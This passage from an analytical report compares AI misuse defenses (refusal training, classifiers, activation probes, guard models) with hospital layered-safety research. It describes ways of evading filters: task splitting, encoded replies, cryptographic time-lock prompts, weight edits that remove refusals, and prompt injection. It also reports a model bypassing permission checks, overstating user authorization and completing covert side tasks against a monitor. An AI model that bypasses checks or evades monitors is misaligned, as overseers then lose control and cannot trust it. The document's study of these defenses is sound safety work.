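The small first-stage classifier accounts for 77% of that, so the researchers replaced it with an activation probe to reduce computation further. The probe uses numbers the guarded model has already computed. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds the results to get a score. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, the researchers estimate that a probe on every layer needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

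Training such a probe raises a difficulty that the 2025 loss left unsolved. Two replies may begin with the same harmless paragraph, after which one becomes dangerous. If training penalizes every token equally, the best estimate for the shared paragraph is 50%, although nothing in it is harmful. Anthropic therefore gives tokens unequal weight:

loss = Σ w_t · L_BCE(y, σ(z̄_t)), where w_t = exp(z̄_t/τ) / Σ exp(z̄_t′/τ)

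z̄_t is the probe's score averaged over the last 16 tokens, σ converts it to a probability, and τ controls how unequal the weights are. Tokens that the probe scores as harmless get almost no weight, so the probe can rate the opening paragraph as harmless without penalty. A confident alarm in a harmless reply gets a large weight, which is appropriate when one alarm can end the reply. Averaging keeps a single odd token from setting off the alarm.

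In the final system, a probe on Claude Sonnet 4.5 monitors every exchange and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a separate exchange classifier. The system then judges those exchanges by a weighted sum of the two scores, 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier. Used alone, the probe had flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did, so it helps that a flag now only sends the exchange to the classifier. Running the larger classifier on so little traffic saves computation but removes some redundancy, because it never examines an exchange that the probe misses.

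Anthropic compared four designs, taking the compute cost of the older pair of classifiers as 100:

| Design | Relative compute cost | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
| Single exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then large one | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The final system costs about one-fortieth as much as the single exchange classifier. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Next generation constitutional classifiers*, estimates that it would add roughly 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4.0.

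The 0.05% refusal rate, or one query in 2,000, comes from a month-long trial on real traffic. In the summary, this is an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%. Little of that drop can be due to the redesign, because the older design refused only 0.073% when the company measured it again for the 2026 comparison. The 0.38% was also an increase in refusals over an unguarded model, while the 0.05% is the share of all queries that the system flagged, whether harmful or not. Refusal rates also depend heavily on how much the rules cover, as the early rerouting of biology questions on Claude Fable 5 showed.

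### General-purpose guard models

Companies that don't build their own classifiers can download a guard model, a safety classifier meant for use with any language model. One example is Llama Guard, which Meta first released in 2023. According to Mozilla.ai's documentation page *Llama Guard*, the software places the user's message, and optionally the reply, in a template that lists 14 categories of hazard, from violent crime to abuse of code interpreters. The model then writes "safe", or "unsafe" followed by the categories involved. Llama Guard 4 has 12 billion parameters and also accepts images, according to NVIDIA's *meta / llama-guard-4-12b*.

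Google's ShieldGemma does a similar job for text and comes in three sizes (Google DeepMind, *ShieldGemma 2*). *Safer and Multimodal* (Kurniawan, Zeng and Mullins, 2025) announced ShieldGemma's successor in March 2025. The successor classifies images, so it doesn't replace the text models.

Newer guard models have far more training data. *TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark for reasoning models, lists about 14,000 training examples for the first Llama Guard, 10,500 for ShieldGemma and 1.19 million for Qwen3Guard, a 2025 model from Alibaba. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard instead takes a policy from the developer as input and outputs a verdict with an explanation.

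Independent tests show that these models balance the two kinds of error differently. *Safety-Flag* (2026) scored four of them and a group of general-purpose language models on the same benchmarks, although some guards' training data included some of the benchmarks.

| Model | Harmless items flagged | Harmful items missed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 4.8% | 34.5% |
| ShieldGemma (9B) | 3.8% | 50.2% |
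| WildGuard (7B) | 13.1% | 10.9% |
| Aegis (7B) | 18.7% | 16.7% |
| General-purpose models (average) | 32.9% | 18.2% |

ShieldGemma's miss rate depends partly on the score threshold at which it flags a prompt. *ExpGuard* (2026), which tests guard models on specialized fields, set thresholds to hold the false-alarm rate constant. ShieldGemma's 9-billion-parameter version caught 20.5% of harmful prompts when allowed to flag 1% of harmless ones, and 54.8% when allowed to flag 5%. Some guard models give only a verdict and no score, so users can't adjust the threshold. The paper *ShieldGemma 2* (2025) criticizes this because applications differ in how much risk they can tolerate.

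Results also change with the test questions. ShieldGemma missed about half of the harmful content in *Safety-Flag*, but in *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026), the smallest versions of ShieldGemma and Llama Guard 3 each blocked more than 98% of harmful medical queries. ShieldGemma wrongly blocked 1.3% of legitimate clinical queries, and Llama Guard 3 wrongly blocked 6.4%.

In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) investigated why guards miss some harmful requests. Karne wrote three versions of each of 647 harmful requests from three benchmarks: one that hints at the aim, one that states it plainly and one that states it bluntly. Language models and human annotators confirmed that the three versions asked for the same thing. Karne fixed each guard's threshold at the level where it flagged 1% of 10,000 harmless prompts.

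| Guard model | Indirect wording flagged | Direct | Blunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 15% | 77% | 94% |
| Qwen3Guard | 40% | 89% | 99% |
| WildGuard | 54% | 88% | 99% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 59% | 74% | 76% |

These guards seem to treat explicit wording as a sign of harm. To test this, Karne measured the average shift in Qwen3Guard's activations from the indirect to the blunt version of a request. Adding that shift to the guard's activations, without changing the text, raised the share of requests it flagged from 26% to 100% on a set of indirect requests that the guarded model had answered. A shift computed from harmless requests alone did nearly as much, so the guard was responding at least partly to bluntness itself. Karne also measured whether the guarded model makes the same mistake, which matters a great deal for layered protection.

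None of these guards is directly comparable to Anthropic's classifiers, which cover far fewer topics. Still, Karne allowed a 1% false alarm rate, while Anthropic set its 2026 classifiers to flag only 0.1% of conversations from the same public collection.

### The cryptographic argument against filters

Better training can reduce misses, but it may not be able to eliminate them. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) uses tools from cryptography to prove that, for some language models, no filter that runs much faster than the model can tell certain harmful prompts from innocent ones.

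The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but slow to solve. One such puzzle asks for

r^(2^t) mod n, where n = p × q is the product of two large prime numbers

The operation "mod n" takes the remainder after division by n. Someone who doesn't know p and q has to start with r and square it t times in a row, and as far as anyone knows, using more computers doesn't speed this up. With r = 2, t = 10 and n = 7 × 11 = 77, this takes ten squarings and ends at 16. Knowing p and q allows a shortcut, which is to divide the exponent, 2¹⁰ = 1,024, by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60 and keep the remainder, 4. Then 2⁴ = 16 gives the same answer. The shortcut saves far more work when t is very large.

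In the proof, the attacker creates a puzzle and encrypts a harmful request so that only the puzzle's solution unlocks it. The attacker then takes a program that writes innocent prompts, normally by using random numbers to choose the words, and replaces those numbers with the puzzle and the encrypted request. The model recovers both from the prompt's words, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and answers it. The filter doesn't have time to solve the puzzle, and without the solution it can't distinguish the prompt from an innocent one.

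The argument assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, as many cryptographers believe, and that the filter has much less computing time than the model. Ball and colleagues defend the second assumption by arguing that a developer with a trustworthy filter as capable as the model could use the filter in the model's place. The most restrictive assumption is that the model carries out all of these steps, which the researchers design it to do. They concede that its behavior is contrived but point out that weaknesses that once looked artificial have led to real attacks, such as a 2016 theft of more than $60 million in cryptocurrency.

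So the theorem rules out a filter that works for every possible model. It doesn't establish how many harmful prompts a good classifier would miss when filtering prompts for an ordinary chatbot, which has not been built to decode hidden puzzles.

A second theorem covers output filters, including filters with more computing time than the model. It concerns outputs that only someone who solves a very long puzzle could recognize as dangerous. This might be true of a complex business plan whose damage is hard to foresee, but not of readable instructions for making a weapon. The researchers accept that output filters are easy to build where harm is easy to recognize.

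Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside the model can't guarantee safety. Their theorems leave open what a filter could do with access to the model's weights and activations. An activation probe has some of that access, but the theorems don't show that partial access is enough to guarantee safety.

### Codes and harmless parts

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) makes an earlier argument that doesn't rely on cryptographic puzzles. It considers a user who asks the model to encode its reply in some reversible way. If the filter receives only the reply and doesn't know the code, any innocent text might be a dangerous one in disguise. To block all disguised harm, the filter would have to block every reply.

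The result assumes that the model can apply any code correctly. Models in 2023 could not do this reliably, and in 2025 using a code still lowered Claude Opus 4's scores. The result also applies strictly only to filters that receive the output alone. The proof does not cover an exchange classifier, which also receives the user's instructions, but some of the underlying difficulties remain, because working out what a set of instructions will make a computer do is impossible in general and often hard in practice. Developers can also refuse codes altogether. Anthropic trained its input classifier to block attempts to set up coded communication, whatever the content.

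It is harder to defend against a user who splits a harmful task into parts. Glukhov and colleagues observed in 2023 that a user could request the components of a piece of ransomware in separate conversations and assemble them afterwards. Each component has legitimate uses, so a classifier that allows it is applying its policy correctly, and greater accuracy on single conversations would not help. However, the attacker must know which parts to request and how they fit together, which a novice may not.

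Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, automated the splitting and tested it. They selected multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and chemistry that Llama Guard 3 flagged as unsafe. A small language model acted as the attacker. It broke each question into innocent-looking ones, put those to a larger model with Llama Guard 3 on both its input and its output, and used the replies to answer the original question. The researchers measured how much the attacker had learned:

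leakage = p_after × log(p_after / p_before)

Here p_before and p_after are the probabilities that the attacker gives the correct answer before and after the exchange. If the probability rises from 0.25 to 0.75, the leakage is 0.75 × log 3, or about 0.82 with natural logarithms.

With Mistral-7B as the attacker, splitting leaked an average of 0.95 on the biology questions, compared with 0.43 for an established automated jailbreak. It set off the filters an average of 0.34 times per attack, compared with 1.15 for the jailbreak, although a typical attack involved about six exchanges. The advantage was smaller on chemistry, and with this attacker it could have been due to chance. Choosing the right answer from a list is very different from building a weapon, so these figures are better evidence that information gets through than of how dangerous it is.

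Glukhov and colleagues also showed that a guarantee against splitting would require limiting the total harmful information an attacker could expect to gain over a set number of queries. One way to do this is to withhold replies at random, more often when a reply could reveal more. The researchers proved that any such limit makes the model less useful, because legitimate users need many of the same facts.

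Developers can still make splitting harder by looking beyond a single conversation. The 2023 paper recommends controlling who gets access and monitoring what users do over time, as computer security engineers have long done. OpenAI does some of this by reviewing accounts that repeatedly trigger its monitors, but an attacker whose questions all look innocent may never trigger them.

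## What does each layer stop that the other does not?

The simplest way to compare the layers is to send the same prompts to a model with different layers switched on. Anthropic did this for its 2025 classifier paper, using a random tenth of the prompts written by outside red-teamers. It had paid them to try to extract answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from a model protected by prototype classifiers. An attack counted as successful if the answer got at least half the score of a typical helpful-only answer on a checklist of harmful details.

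| Configuration | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Helpful-only model | about 16% |
| Model with refusal training | about 14% |
| Refusal training and an input classifier | 2% |
| Refusal training, input and output classifiers | 0.5% |

Nearly all of the protection here seems to have come from the classifiers rather than refusal training. The automated test described earlier, in which attack success fell from 86% to 4.4% with classifiers on, supports this. Anthropic had removed prompts that failed to get a harmful answer from a helpful-only model, so the success rate without either layer would have been close to 100%. Refusal training stopped roughly one in seven of those attacks, and about one in eight of the red-teamers' attacks that worked on the helpful-only model.

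### Why the choice of prompts matters

Neither set of prompts is enough to rank the layers in general. The automated set consists of jailbreaks, many of which use published techniques developed to defeat refusal training. Anthropic also tuned the classifiers' thresholds on its jailbreak dataset, which gave the classifiers some advantage.

The red-teamers wrote their prompts to get past classifiers, often by rewording a question until it seemed harmless. This gives a model little reason to refuse, and it can also change the question's meaning. Anthropic suspects this is why even the helpful-only model gave a harmful answer to only 16% of the prompts.

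The prototype classifiers were also very strict. They refused 44% of ordinary traffic, and blocking prompts at random at that rate would have cut attack success from 14% to about 8%. But strictness can't be the main explanation for their results, because Anthropic's improved classifiers did even better on the same prompts while blocking far less ordinary traffic. However, the red-teamers had not had a chance to adapt to the improved version.

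The results were nearly the opposite on openly harmful tasks. For its September 2026 system card, Anthropic tested whether its newest model could run a deceptive political campaign on simulated social media. The helpful-only version scored 29.5 out of 32 at discouraging people from voting and 28.5 at inflaming social divisions. The fully trained version refused both tasks, so there was no harmful output for a classifier to block.

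In its 2026 classifier paper, Anthropic cites the earlier results as showing that the whole system's robustness depends mainly on the robustness of its classifiers. That is a fair reading for skilled attackers asking about weapons, but not for people who simply ask for something harmful, since refusal training stops most of them.

The paper also reports no test of a helpful-only model behind both classifiers, so readers can't work out whether the two layers failed independently. Refusal training lowered attack success by 2 percentage points. If the classifiers would have caught all of those attacks anyway, a helpful-only model behind them would have had an attack success rate of 0.5%. If they would have caught none, the rate would have been 2.5%. If the layers failed independently, it would have been about 0.6%.

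### One harm in 2024, many in 2026

In *Jailbreak Defense in a Narrow Domain*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2024) compared more kinds of defense against a single harm, helping someone make a bomb. They chose a narrow harm because it seemed easier to defend against. People graded the replies and counted one as harmful only if it gave usable details well beyond what Wikipedia contains.

The researchers tested seven models from Anthropic and OpenAI with ordinary safety training, three versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo that they had trained further on 3,725 jailbreak prompts, and five existing classifiers. They also built a "transcript classifier", an early example of an exchange classifier, which works through a checklist before classifying the exchange. Every defense failed at least once, but they often failed on different attacks.

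A set of 321 existing jailbreaks worked on only two of the seven models tested, both versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo. One hand-written prompt, adapted to each model, worked on all seven at least 20% of the time, and on GPT-4o every time. Extra training on jailbreaks helped against similar jailbreaks, but the hand-written prompt still worked 10% to 60% of the time.

An attacker could defeat all five existing classifiers by having the guarded model write text into its reply that misled them about what to judge. One of the five, which ran on GPT-4o, had done well against every other attack the researchers tried on it.

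The new classifier withstood both that attack and the hand-written prompt, although the researchers had improved its instructions after volunteers found a related weakness. One of the 321 existing jailbreaks consistently beat it. The classifier was guarding GPT-3.5 Turbo in that test, and none of the 321 had worked on GPT-4o or the Claude 3 models. So each layer could stop an attack that the other missed. The classifier stopped a prompt that always worked on GPT-4o, and better-trained models stopped the jailbreak that always beat the classifier. The study measured models and classifiers differently, so it can't establish which layer was stronger, and all of these systems are now old.

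Karne provides a newer comparison that uses ordinary rewording instead of jailbreaks. The guarded model, Google's Gemma-4-31B, answered 12 of the 647 harmful requests when they were worded bluntly, 71 when they were worded directly and 340 when they were worded indirectly. A request counted as answered if the model complied in at least one of eight tries.

Estimates from Karne's published rates show that how much a classifier adds depends on which classifier it is. With gpt-oss-safeguard, the classifier that flagged the most, both layers stopped about 30% of the indirect requests. The classifier alone stopped another 29%, the model alone stopped 18%, and about 24% got past both. With Llama Guard 3, the classifier alone stopped only about 2%, and half of the requests got past both layers.

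### Which harms each layer covers

Refusal training usually covers far more kinds of harm than output classifiers do. Anthropic tested Claude Fable 5.1 without its production classifiers on harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages, and 94.67% of the replies were harmless. That was almost two percentage points below Claude Opus 5, mostly because of replies about illegal drugs and, to a lesser extent, disordered eating and targeted violence. Fable's additional classifiers focus on cybersecurity and biology, so they are not aimed at those areas.

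A classifier can reduce harmful responses outside its main subject. Anthropic tested requests to build systems for producing or spreading child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images. The model gave some technical help in a small number of cases, and production safeguards such as the cyber classifiers reduced how often this happened.

In the subject area it covers, a classifier can stop work that the developer doesn't want to train the model to refuse. With safeguards off, the model wrote fully working exploits (programs that take advantage of a security flaw) in 245 of 250 attempts on a test that used a flawed version of the Firefox browser. With the cyber classifiers on, flagged requests go to the older Opus 4.8, and Fable 5.1 performs almost identically to Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks. Anthropic had reported the same effect for Fable 5 in June 2026. Mythos 5.1 has the same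 weights as Fable 5.1 and is meant to make this work available to vetted security professionals, so training the model to refuse it would take it away from them too.

Classifiers can also draw fine distinctions. Fable 5.1's classifiers let people look for flaws in source code, which defenders usually have, but block the same search in compiled programs, where it is more often an attacker's technique.

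### Context and partial answers

A classifier typically allows or blocks a whole reply, while a model can complete part of a task and leave out the rest. When a tester asked for a scene in a novel involving a deceptive phone call about polling locations, Mythos 5.1 helped with the scene but left out the caller's script, explaining that the script would work just as well outside the story.

The same responsiveness to context makes a model easier to persuade. Anthropic's reviewers found that Mythos 5.1 sometimes helped before establishing the user's intent, and sometimes relaxed a refusal later in the conversation. It was slightly more willing than its predecessor to write in the voice of an extremist when the user presented the request as an academic or historical exercise. Such a framing can't influence an output classifier that never receives the conversation, but without that context the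 classifier can also miss the disguised replies described earlier.

Partial answers can fail too. Fable 5.1 sometimes refused an explicit request about drugs and then gave related practical details. Some guard models may be poorly prepared for replies like this. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) found that putting a refusal phrase at the start of harmful replies caused all seven models it reports on to rate some of them as harmless. Training data may be the reason, since WildGuardMix, one of the datasets the paper audited, contains no harmful replies that include a refusal, and another contains only 114 such replies.

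Bypassing a classifier doesn't necessarily lead to harm. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* discusses a reported way around that model's cyber safeguards. According to the company, the technique gave access only to routine defensive work that the safeguards block as a precaution, and several less capable models could find the same flaws.

### Fixing a weakness

Classifiers are usually quicker to change than trained dispositions, because a developer can retrain a classifier without changing the model it guards. When Fable 5 came out in June 2026, Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* described its biology and cyber filters as apparently "quite sensitive". It also quoted Anthropic's early figure that more than 95% of sessions never fell back to a weaker model. By August 7, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) had announced an update that removed most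 of the biology fallbacks.

Retraining a model's refusals reliably is harder. In preliminary experiments for its 2025 paper, Anthropic fine-tuned models on attacks that had succeeded, but the improvement did not reliably carry over to new settings, for example from ordinary text to code.

Developers can adjust a model's behavior more quickly by changing its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before each conversation. With the system prompt from Anthropic's website, Fable 5.1's share of harmless replies rose from 94.67% to 99.53%, and needless refusals rose from 0% to 0.34%. Businesses that build on the model through Anthropic's programming interface don't get those instructions automatically, and Anthropic encourages them to add their own safety instructions.

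### Harm that starts with the model

Refusals and misuse classifiers both address users who ask for something harmful. An AI agent, which runs commands and operates other software, can also do harm that nobody requested. In fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, Anthropic's internal monitoring caught Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks to finish the user's task. It sometimes did this by overstating what the user had authorized. Anthropic had reported similar behavior at a similarly low rate for Opus 5.

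A classifier that checks for weapons information isn't designed to flag an agent that skips a permission check. Preventing this depends on the model's trained disposition, limits on what the agent can access, or a classifier with a different policy. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has such a classifier, which blocks potentially dangerous actions before they run.

If the disposition fails, however, such a classifier may have to catch a model that is good at avoiding detection. Anthropic uses an evaluation called LinuxArena to measure how often a model can complete a covert side task without a monitor noticing. Against a monitor based on Opus 4.8, Mythos 5.1 succeeded 22% of the time with extended thinking off and 13.9% with it on.

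Harm can also start with a third party. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent will read, such as an email, and the user may be innocent. Gray Swan, a security company, tested Fable 5.1 without any safeguards specific to prompt injection. Single attempts succeeded 0.1% of the time, and the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts was 1.0%. The cyber and biology classifiers were on and diverted 23% of the test runs to Opus 4.8, but attacks succeeded about as often in those runs (0.06%) as in the runs Fable 5.1 handled itself (0.07%). The models seem to have provided most of the protection in this test.

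### When users have the weights

When a developer publishes a model's weights, people can run the model on their own computers without the classifiers. A business that offers the model to customers may well add a guard model, but someone who wants harmful answers has no reason to. The model's trained refusals come with the weights, so at first they are the only layer left.

In some models, trained dispositions are also easy to remove with the kind of weight edit described earlier, and researchers have started other experiments from models edited this way. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) selected edited models that refused fewer than 5% of the prompts in small held-out test sets.

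Checking whether an edit has worked costs very little. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (2025), which examines this kind of edit, used an OpenAI model to judge whether each of 2,000 replies from 20 models was a refusal. The judging cost $5.07.

Someone with the weights can therefore bypass both layers. The remaining protection is the model's lack of dangerous knowledge. Developers can filter dangerous material out of the training data, or try to make a trained model forget it. According to Anthropic's 2025 paper, trying to make a model forget often fails to erase the knowledge fully, and filtering is less flexible than classifiers, which a developer can update when a new threat appears.

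### When customers fine-tune a hosted model

Some providers let customers fine-tune a model that stays on the provider's servers. The customer's examples can weaken the model's refusals, deliberately or by accident, but the provider's classifiers stay in place. Fine-tuning can also strengthen refusals. When Wang and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on jailbreaks, the success rate of 321 existing jailbreaks fell from 4.36% to zero, although using more attack examples also made the model refuse harmless requests more often.

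In the worst case, the customer ends up with something close to a helpful-only model behind the provider's classifiers, a configuration that Anthropic's comparison did not include. On the red-teamers' prompts, its attack success rate could have been anywhere from 0.5% to 2.5%, compared with 16% with neither layer. Even at 2.5%, the classifiers would have stopped more than four-fifths of the successful attacks.

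The early GPT-6.2 Astra that SecureBio tested also had weakened refusals on one biology test, although customer fine-tuning was not the cause. The rest of the pipeline made up for the weakness.

Protection would be much weaker for subjects that the provider's classifiers don't cover. A general-purpose guard could provide some of the missing protection, but the ones Karne tested missed many indirectly worded requests.

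Fine-tuning could also weaken a classifier system that relies on an activation probe for its first check, as Anthropic's 2026 design does. If a customer's training changes the model's activations enough, a probe trained on the original model might miss more harmful exchanges, and the larger classifier would never receive them. A provider could retrain the probe for each customized model or run the larger classifier on every exchange, but either would cost more.

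## What has patient-safety research found about layered defenses?

Hospitals also use layered defenses. A doctor's drug order typically passes through ordering software, a pharmacist and one or two nurses before the patient receives the drug, and each can stop a mistake. For decades, researchers have studied how such layers fail. Many work from the theory behind the Swiss cheese model, which James Reason began to develop in the 1980s.

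### Reason's theory

*Human error* (Reason, 2000), a short article for doctors, contrasts two ways of explaining an accident. In the person approach, investigators look for whoever made the mistake and blame carelessness, forgetfulness or poor motivation, so the remedies are retraining, discipline and warning posters. In the system approach, they assume that people make mistakes even in the best organizations and ask why the defenses failed to stop this one. Reason prefers the system approach because errors fall into patterns. The same circumstances tend to provoke the same mistake in different people, and the best people often make the worst mistakes.

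In Reason's account, hazardous technologies have many defensive layers. Some are engineered, such as alarms and automatic shutdowns, while others depend on people or procedures. Every layer has weaknesses, which he compared to the holes in a slice of Swiss cheese, except that these holes keep opening, closing and moving. A hole in one layer usually does no harm, but harm occurs when the holes in many layers briefly line up and a hazard passes through all of them.

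Holes in defenses come from active failures and latent conditions. An active failure is an unsafe act by someone in direct contact with the patient or system, and its effect is usually short-lived. Reason's example is the operators at Chernobyl, who broke plant procedures and switched off one safety system after another. A latent condition is a weakness that designers, managers or writers of procedures built in earlier, sometimes through a reasonable decision. It can make errors more likely, as understaffing does, or leave a lasting gap in a defense, as an untrustworthy alarm does. Latent conditions may lie dormant for years before they combine with an active failure. An organization can find and fix latent conditions before an accident, which is seldom possible with active failures.

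The idea of stacked defenses came from nuclear engineering. *Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee and Le Coze, 2020), a history of the Swiss cheese model, traces the first version to 1987, when the nuclear engineer John Wreathall drew a row of overlapping planes and James Reason added the holes. A colleague in air safety suggested the comparison to Swiss cheese a few years later.

### A fatal injection

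Reason often returned to a death at a hospital in Nottingham, England, in January 2001. The patient was 18 and had largely recovered from leukemia. His treatment included vincristine, which was meant for injection into a vein, and another drug meant for injection into the spine. Vincristine in the spine causes nerve damage that is usually irreversible and often fatal. Two junior doctors injected both drugs into his spine, and he died just over three weeks later.

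The hospital knew about this danger and had several defenses against it.

| Defense | What happened |
|---|---|
| The hospital's protocol put the two drugs on different days | Nurses had both drugs brought to the ward on the same day, to save patients trouble |
| The pharmacy had to pack the drugs separately | It released both in one clear bag |
| The vincristine syringe carried a warning against spinal use | A label partly covered the warning |
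| A more senior doctor had to supervise spinal injections | The supervisor had been in the job for three days, and supervising was not yet among his duties |

The supervising doctor handed over the syringes and read out the patient's name, the drug and the dose, but not the route. His colleague asked whether the vincristine was meant for the spine. The supervisor did not grasp why the question mattered, and the injection went ahead. These were active failures. Most of the other failures, including the use of syringes that both fitted the spinal needle, were in place before either doctor entered the room.

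The case also shows how one cause can defeat several safeguards. The patient often missed appointments, and staff didn't expect him to come in on two separate days. Wanting to help, they bypassed the rules that the two drugs be given on separate days and packaged separately. Reason's *Individual and Collective Mindfulness* (2008) calls this a "lethal convergence of benevolence". The safeguards also weakened one another. Each doctor overestimated what the other knew, and the supervisor could reasonably have assumed that so many safeguards would never all fail and leave him holding both drugs.

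The UK had seen 14 similar accidents since 1985, with different staff each time, so blaming the two doctors would not have prevented the next one. Noble and Donaldson, in *The quest to eliminate intrathecal vincristine errors*, describe the problem as a classic systems error that had resisted solution for nearly 40 years. The Joint Commission (2023), which accredits American hospitals, advises them to dilute vincristine in a small bag that holds too much fluid to inject into a spine. Its examples are at least 25 milliliters for children and 50 for adults. It also recommends double-checks, but the bag still protects patients when the people doing the checks are new, rushed or mistaken.

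Reason argued for training junior staff to recognize risky situations as well as for fixing the system, because a person can sometimes stop a failure that no designer anticipated. In one heart operation on a newborn, a nurse repeatedly warned that a swab was missing, but the surgeon carried on. She finally refused to hand over any more instruments until he looked for it, and he found it pressing on a coronary artery.

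### What the picture leaves out

The Swiss cheese picture spread quickly because it seems easy to understand. Perneger tested this in *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* (2005) with a questionnaire that showed the picture without its labels. He recruited volunteers at a healthcare conference and online, and analyzed the answers of the 85 who said they knew the model well. They correctly classified 66.5% of 23 statements about it, compared with 50% expected from guessing.

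Perneger surveyed people who rated themselves as familiar with the Swiss cheese model. Of these, 72% recognized a slice as a barrier that protects patients, but only 48% chose the arrow's intended meaning, the path from a hazard to harm, and only 31% identified an active error as one of the holes. When Perneger asked how to make care safer, 89% would plug a hole but only 32% would add a slice. His sample was small and self-selected, and he counted answers as correct if they agreed with his own reading of Reason. Even so, the respondents disagreed widely about what the picture showed.

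Other critics object to the model itself. Some say it is underspecified because it gives investigators no way to tell what counts as a slice or a hole in a real workplace and doesn't explain how a manager's decision leads to a nurse's mistake. Others, including the safety researchers Erik Hollnagel, Sidney Dekker and Nancy Leveson, think it makes accidents look too much like a linear sequence of events. Leveson also pointed out that the model assumes the barriers are independent and the holes line up partly by chance. *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* still groups it with a 1930s model that portrays an accident as a row of falling dominoes.

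Larouzee and Le Coze reply that the critics judge Reason by the simplified drawing he made for doctors in 2000. His earlier versions traced management decisions through working conditions to the people and barriers at the front line. A 1993 version added a path by which such decisions damage the barriers directly, so an accident can happen without any unsafe act at the front line. They also suggest that some critics had commercial reasons to replace the model because they were safety consultants selling their own methods, though Reason was a consultant too.

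This is a good defense of Reason's work as a whole, but it doesn't make the drawing useful for prediction. Reason himself said that no experiment could refute the Swiss cheese model and that he had never intended it as a scientific model of that kind. It can remind an organization to look beyond the last person who touched the patient, but how much protection two particular layers give together depends on whether they tend to fail on the same cases, which the model can't show.

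Researchers have tried to supply the missing detail in several ways. In 2000, Scott Shappell and Douglas Wiegmann turned Reason's categories into a classification system for aviation accidents that lists specific failures for investigators to look for, from a pilot's mistakes to the organization's use of resources. Perneger recommended going back to Reason's fuller diagrams from the 1990s, which show the causes of each weakness. Leveson proposed dropping the idea of barriers and treating accidents as failures to control a system, for example when a controller acts on a wrong belief about the system's state.

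### Two nurses, one dose

The most common deliberate second layer in a hospital is the double-check, where a second nurse verifies a drug before the first nurse gives it. Policies usually require an independent check, where the second nurse works out the answer without hearing the first nurse's. In a primed check, the first nurse says something like "this is 5 milligrams of morphine, can you confirm?" and the second nurse is likely to see what they expect.

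In 2016, trained observers at a children's hospital in Sydney watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses. Hospital policy required an independent double-check for 3,563 of these doses. A reviewer then compared each dose with the patient's chart, without knowing whether nurses had double-checked it.

| Check on doses that required one | Doses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 36 | 1.0% |
| Primed | 3,296 | 92.5% |
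| Incomplete or missing | 231 | 6.5% |

Nurses made 72 errors per 100 doses with a double-check and 71 per 100 without a complete one. These rates are high because the researchers counted any departure from the order, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy, many of them minor. The errors were no less serious with a double-check. Each check took the second nurse an average of 6.4 minutes, and the checks cost the hospital an estimated 2.7 million Australian dollars a year.

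Double-checks seemed to work better when they were voluntary. When a check wasn't required, nurses made 29 errors per 100 doses if they asked for one and 37 if they did not. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for the nurses' experience and other factors. But nurses chose which doses to check, so the checked doses may have differed in ways the adjustment missed.

Other evidence is limited. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019) reviewed 13 studies and rated three as good. One of those found fewer errors with double-checking, another found no association, and the third measured only how often nurses did the checks. None of the 13 measured harm to patients. A later evaluation studied a service that stopped requiring double-checks for high-risk drugs. Errors, lengths of stay and deaths did not increase over 40 months among 4,417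 children, according to Hospital + Healthcare's *Outdated, overused and ineffective*. That is weak evidence that the checks were useless, since serious errors are rare and hospitals often fail to record less serious ones.

Independent checks are so rare on real wards that these studies could not establish whether they would help. *Is independent double checking superior to single checking*, a randomized trial published in March 2026, tested them in a simulation. Eighty-two nurses from two children's hospitals worked in pairs to prepare drugs, with errors planted among them. Sometimes one nurse checked alone, and sometimes both had to check separately.

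| Nurses | Errors caught, single check | Errors caught, independent double-check |
|---|---|---|
| All | 66.3% | 77.7% |
| Five or more years' experience | 63.2% | 82.5% |
| Less than five years' experience | 73.0% | 67.0% |

The second check helped, but less than it would have if the nurses had missed errors independently. One nurse alone missed about 34% of the errors. With independent misses, two such nurses would both have missed about 11% (0.337 × 0.337), and the pair would have caught 89% instead of 78%. Their misses were not statistically independent, even though they followed an independent checking procedure.

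Part of the reason is that people work differently in pairs. The trial found signs of social loafing, which means putting less effort into a shared task. It was strongest among the less experienced nurses, who caught 26% more errors when checking alone than when they were the first checker in a pair. Their overall performance was 73% with single-checking and 67% with double-checking. That difference could be due to chance, but they clearly did not gain as the experienced nurses did. In an earlier simulation, the second checker talked some nurses out of a justified worry they had voiced.

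Nurses also have practical reasons to skip a check or do it badly. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 studies and found that interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded medication rooms, the lack of a free colleague and a belief that the particular drug was low-risk all hindered double-checking. A hospital's records may show none of this, because two people can sign a chart without each working out the dose.

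### Alerts and barcodes

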